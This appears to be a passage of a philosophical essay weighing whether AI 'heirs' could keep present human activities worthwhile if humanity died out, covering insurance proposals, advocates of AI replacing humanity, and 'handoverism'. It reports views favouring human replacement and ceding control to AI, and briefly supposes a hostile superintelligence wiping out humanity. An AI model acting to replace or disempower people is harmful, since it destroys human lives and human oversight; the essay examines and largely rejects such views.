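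The llamas are disturbing partly because they sterilise the chimps, whereas nobody causes the infertility in the succession scenario. The llamas also owe nothing to chimp culture, while AI heirs might have learned almost everything they know from people. They would be more like llamas who had grown up among the chimps and learned to use their tools. Someone who believes in background dependence could reasonably think that such heirs partly continued the chain, which would put *b* between its value for no successors and 1.

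The chain would be easier to extend if the heirs had once been human. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, who opposes replacing humanity in any form, distinguishes people who want new AIs to displace us from people who want us to become posthumans, perhaps by uploading our minds to computers. If a person could survive as an upload, her life would connect the human generations with the posthuman ones. On the animalist view she couldn't survive, and the computer would contain a new being with her memories. The AI heirs of the succession scenario are newly made either way, so they could belong to the chain only through what they learned from us and whom they lived with.

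### What a small or a large *d* means for each side

If *d* is small, most of the last people's activities would keep their value even if AIs replaced humanity, so lost value is a weak objection to replacement. But a small *d* equally weakens Danaher's reason for wanting artificial offspring, which is that they would give more meaning to lives now. When *d* is 0.2, present activities would be worth 0.2 less with heirs who supplied nothing than with a human future, and ideal heirs would add only 0.2 to what those activities would be worth with no successors. An advocate of AI heirs can't use Frankfurt to dismiss the objection and then use Scheffler to argue that the heirs are very important.

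A large *d* strengthens both the objection to replacing people and the reason to build AI heirs, and *s* determines which matters more. If *d* is 0.7 and AI heirs could supply only 10 per cent of it, people would keep 37 per cent of what they value, and the objection to replacement would be very serious. If AI heirs could supply 80 per cent of it, people would keep 86 per cent, and a generation that had become infertile would have an excellent reason to build them.

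That reason applies only when the alternative is having no successors. A human future preserves all of the value, so AI heirs can at best equal it if *s* is at most 1. Anna's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer AI heirs to human descendants. Present activities would give Danaher such a reason only if AI heirs made those activities *more* valuable than human descendants would, or were so much less likely to die out that this outweighed their other shortcomings.

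Neither conclusion would make it permissible to end humanity. The figure *d* measures what our activities lose when later people are missing, and it leaves out other things people care about. A government that secretly sterilised everybody would wrong everyone who wanted children, even if *d* were 0 and so every quartet and dinner kept its full value. Similarly, an AI could not justify killing everyone by promising to play their symphonies.

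The figure also leaves out the worth of future lives to those who would live them. Many philosophers think it would be a great loss if billions of people who would have had good lives never existed, whether or not anyone alive today needed them. Others think nobody is worse off for never being born. Scheffler's argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what future people do for us.

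The worth of future lives can also count in favour of replacing humans with AIs. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics covering both, describes a "temptation of replacement" for utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. If digital minds are cheaper to run than people, quicker to multiply and easier to keep happy, the same resources would produce more well-being without us. *Eigenism* compares this with Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. It rejects replacement, partly because it holds that copying minds on a huge scale adds relatively little to a community.

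Whether or not that is a good answer to utilitarians, a different estimate of *d* would not change their minds. If they expected digital minds to flourish for a billion years, they could accept that the last human generation would find its work pointless, because that loss would be tiny by comparison. If they doubted that digital minds felt anything, they would oppose replacement even if the last generation's work kept all its value.

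### Successors as insurance

AI heirs seem much less objectionable as a fallback. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) assume that sentient beings are the primary source of value in the universe, and conclude that we must try to prevent human extinction. But if a changing climate or an incurable virus made extinction very likely, they think it would be wise to build successors who could rescue that value "at least partially".

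Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes a robot can learn to take the place of her seriously ill daughter. Humanoid robots would observe particular people and copy their voices, memories, tastes and affections. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would give the decision to an algorithm because they doubt that a vote could settle it.

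They expect that the robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and accept that the robots would therefore preserve only part of what is valuable about a human world, but think this would still be better than nothing. The robots could behave well towards one another and extend our knowledge, and might even restart life on earth and guide its evolution towards beings like us. That last possibility is remote, but it would change the earlier estimates. If AI heirs brought human beings back, the cancer researcher would have patients again, and the heirs' share of projects for human benefit could be far higher than 10 per cent.

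Lavazza and Vilaça consider how much value the world would contain, which is a separate question from what their robots would do for people's activities now. A policy could do well by one measure and fail by the other.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler replies to them in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, where he calls the proposal an insurance policy. He raises the worry that they accept extinction too quickly, and that people might do better to spend the money and effort on preventing it. But he grants that nobody can be sure of preventing it, so refusing even to consider a fallback could be irresponsible.

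The formula gives some support to Erler's worry. If the chance of extinction is *p* and our activities lose value in proportion to it, the expected loss is *pd* without AI heirs and *pd*(1 − *s*) with them. Whatever *d* is, heirs who could supply 28 per cent of what depends on the future would therefore reduce the expected loss by 28 per cent, as would cutting the chance of extinction by 28 per cent. For protecting the value of present activities, the insurance is the better choice only if it takes fewer resources than an equal percentage cut in the risk. Cutting the risk would also protect people's lives and their chance to have children, which the insurance would not.

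Artificial successors might be no help as insurance against a hostile AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of them, if enough were ready in time, might stop a superintelligent AI from thwarting the plan. Erler answers that AIs able to do this could presumably have stopped it from wiping out humanity too, so successors would not be needed.

His main doubt is about heirs who aren't conscious. He thinks few of us would want many extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of what we were doing, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel. He adds that nobody else would consciously read the novel either. He likewise doubts that a world of unconscious AIs would have much value, however far they advanced science and culture.

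This is persuasive about novels, because if AI heirs read without experiencing anything, the last novelist would have no more of an audience than if a printer kept producing copies of her book. It is less persuasive about theorems, since unconscious machines can, according to Lavazza and Vilaça, pursue knowledge, probably more efficiently than we can. But if a lack of consciousness reduced the share of art and knowledge that heirs could supply from 80 per cent to 10, they would restore only 7 of Scheffler's 70 units, and Anna would lose most of her case.

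Erler suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI. He also describes a "benign" form of extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members live on as posthumans. The composer would then not need heirs to listen to her symphony, because she could hear it herself. But the robots Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind would learn about her from recordings and stories, without any direct transfer from her brain. Even on the psychological approach to personal identity, such a robot sounds more like a very good impersonator than like the composer.

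### People who favour succession

Some people want AI to replace humanity even if humanity could survive. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

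The organiser, an AI market researcher called Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The astronomer Martin Rees has expressed a similar view on Faggella's interview series. According to The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he thinks the real tragedy would be missing the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species.

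These arguments are about how good the future would be, so they don't depend on whether AI heirs could keep our present activities worthwhile. A large *d* wouldn't refute Faggella, and he can't reassure the cancer researcher by describing the bliss of beings who will never be ill. Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a fair reply to anyone who ignores what human beings want, but it doesn't show that the lives of conscious AIs would count for nothing, because they would be valuable to themselves too.

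Elon Musk wrote on X in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and does little after that. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, though such a short post could mean several things. Taken literally, the comparison implies that *d* is close to 1, because a bootloader that starts nothing is useless. Frankfurt's artist is a good counterexample, because her painting would be marvellous even if no machine ever reached another star.

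Other advocates say AIs would carry on something of ours, which is closer to Scheffler's concern. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traces the idea to roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1987 that machines would surpass us and that we could be proud when they called themselves our descendants. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which have learned from human writing.

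Learning from our writing would help AI heirs understand what we cared about, but it would not guarantee that they cared about it themselves. Whether the researcher is right about the human spirit therefore depends on what the AIs do. Even if he is right, his argument supports AI heirs only as an alternative to having no heirs. Human children learn from human writing too, and they can also fall ill, vote and carry on a family, so he has given no reason to do without them. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts succession only on these terms. It says that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but it rejects choosing one because it would be better than us.

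Handing over power to AI is a separate proposal, although some people support both. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to an all-powerful AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports this, but Williams doubts him. If people under such an AI went on having children, the composer would still have human listeners and the cancer researcher would still have patients. The councillor who wanted her city to govern itself would have much more to lose, because residents could keep meeting in her assemblies for centuries without the power to decide anything important.
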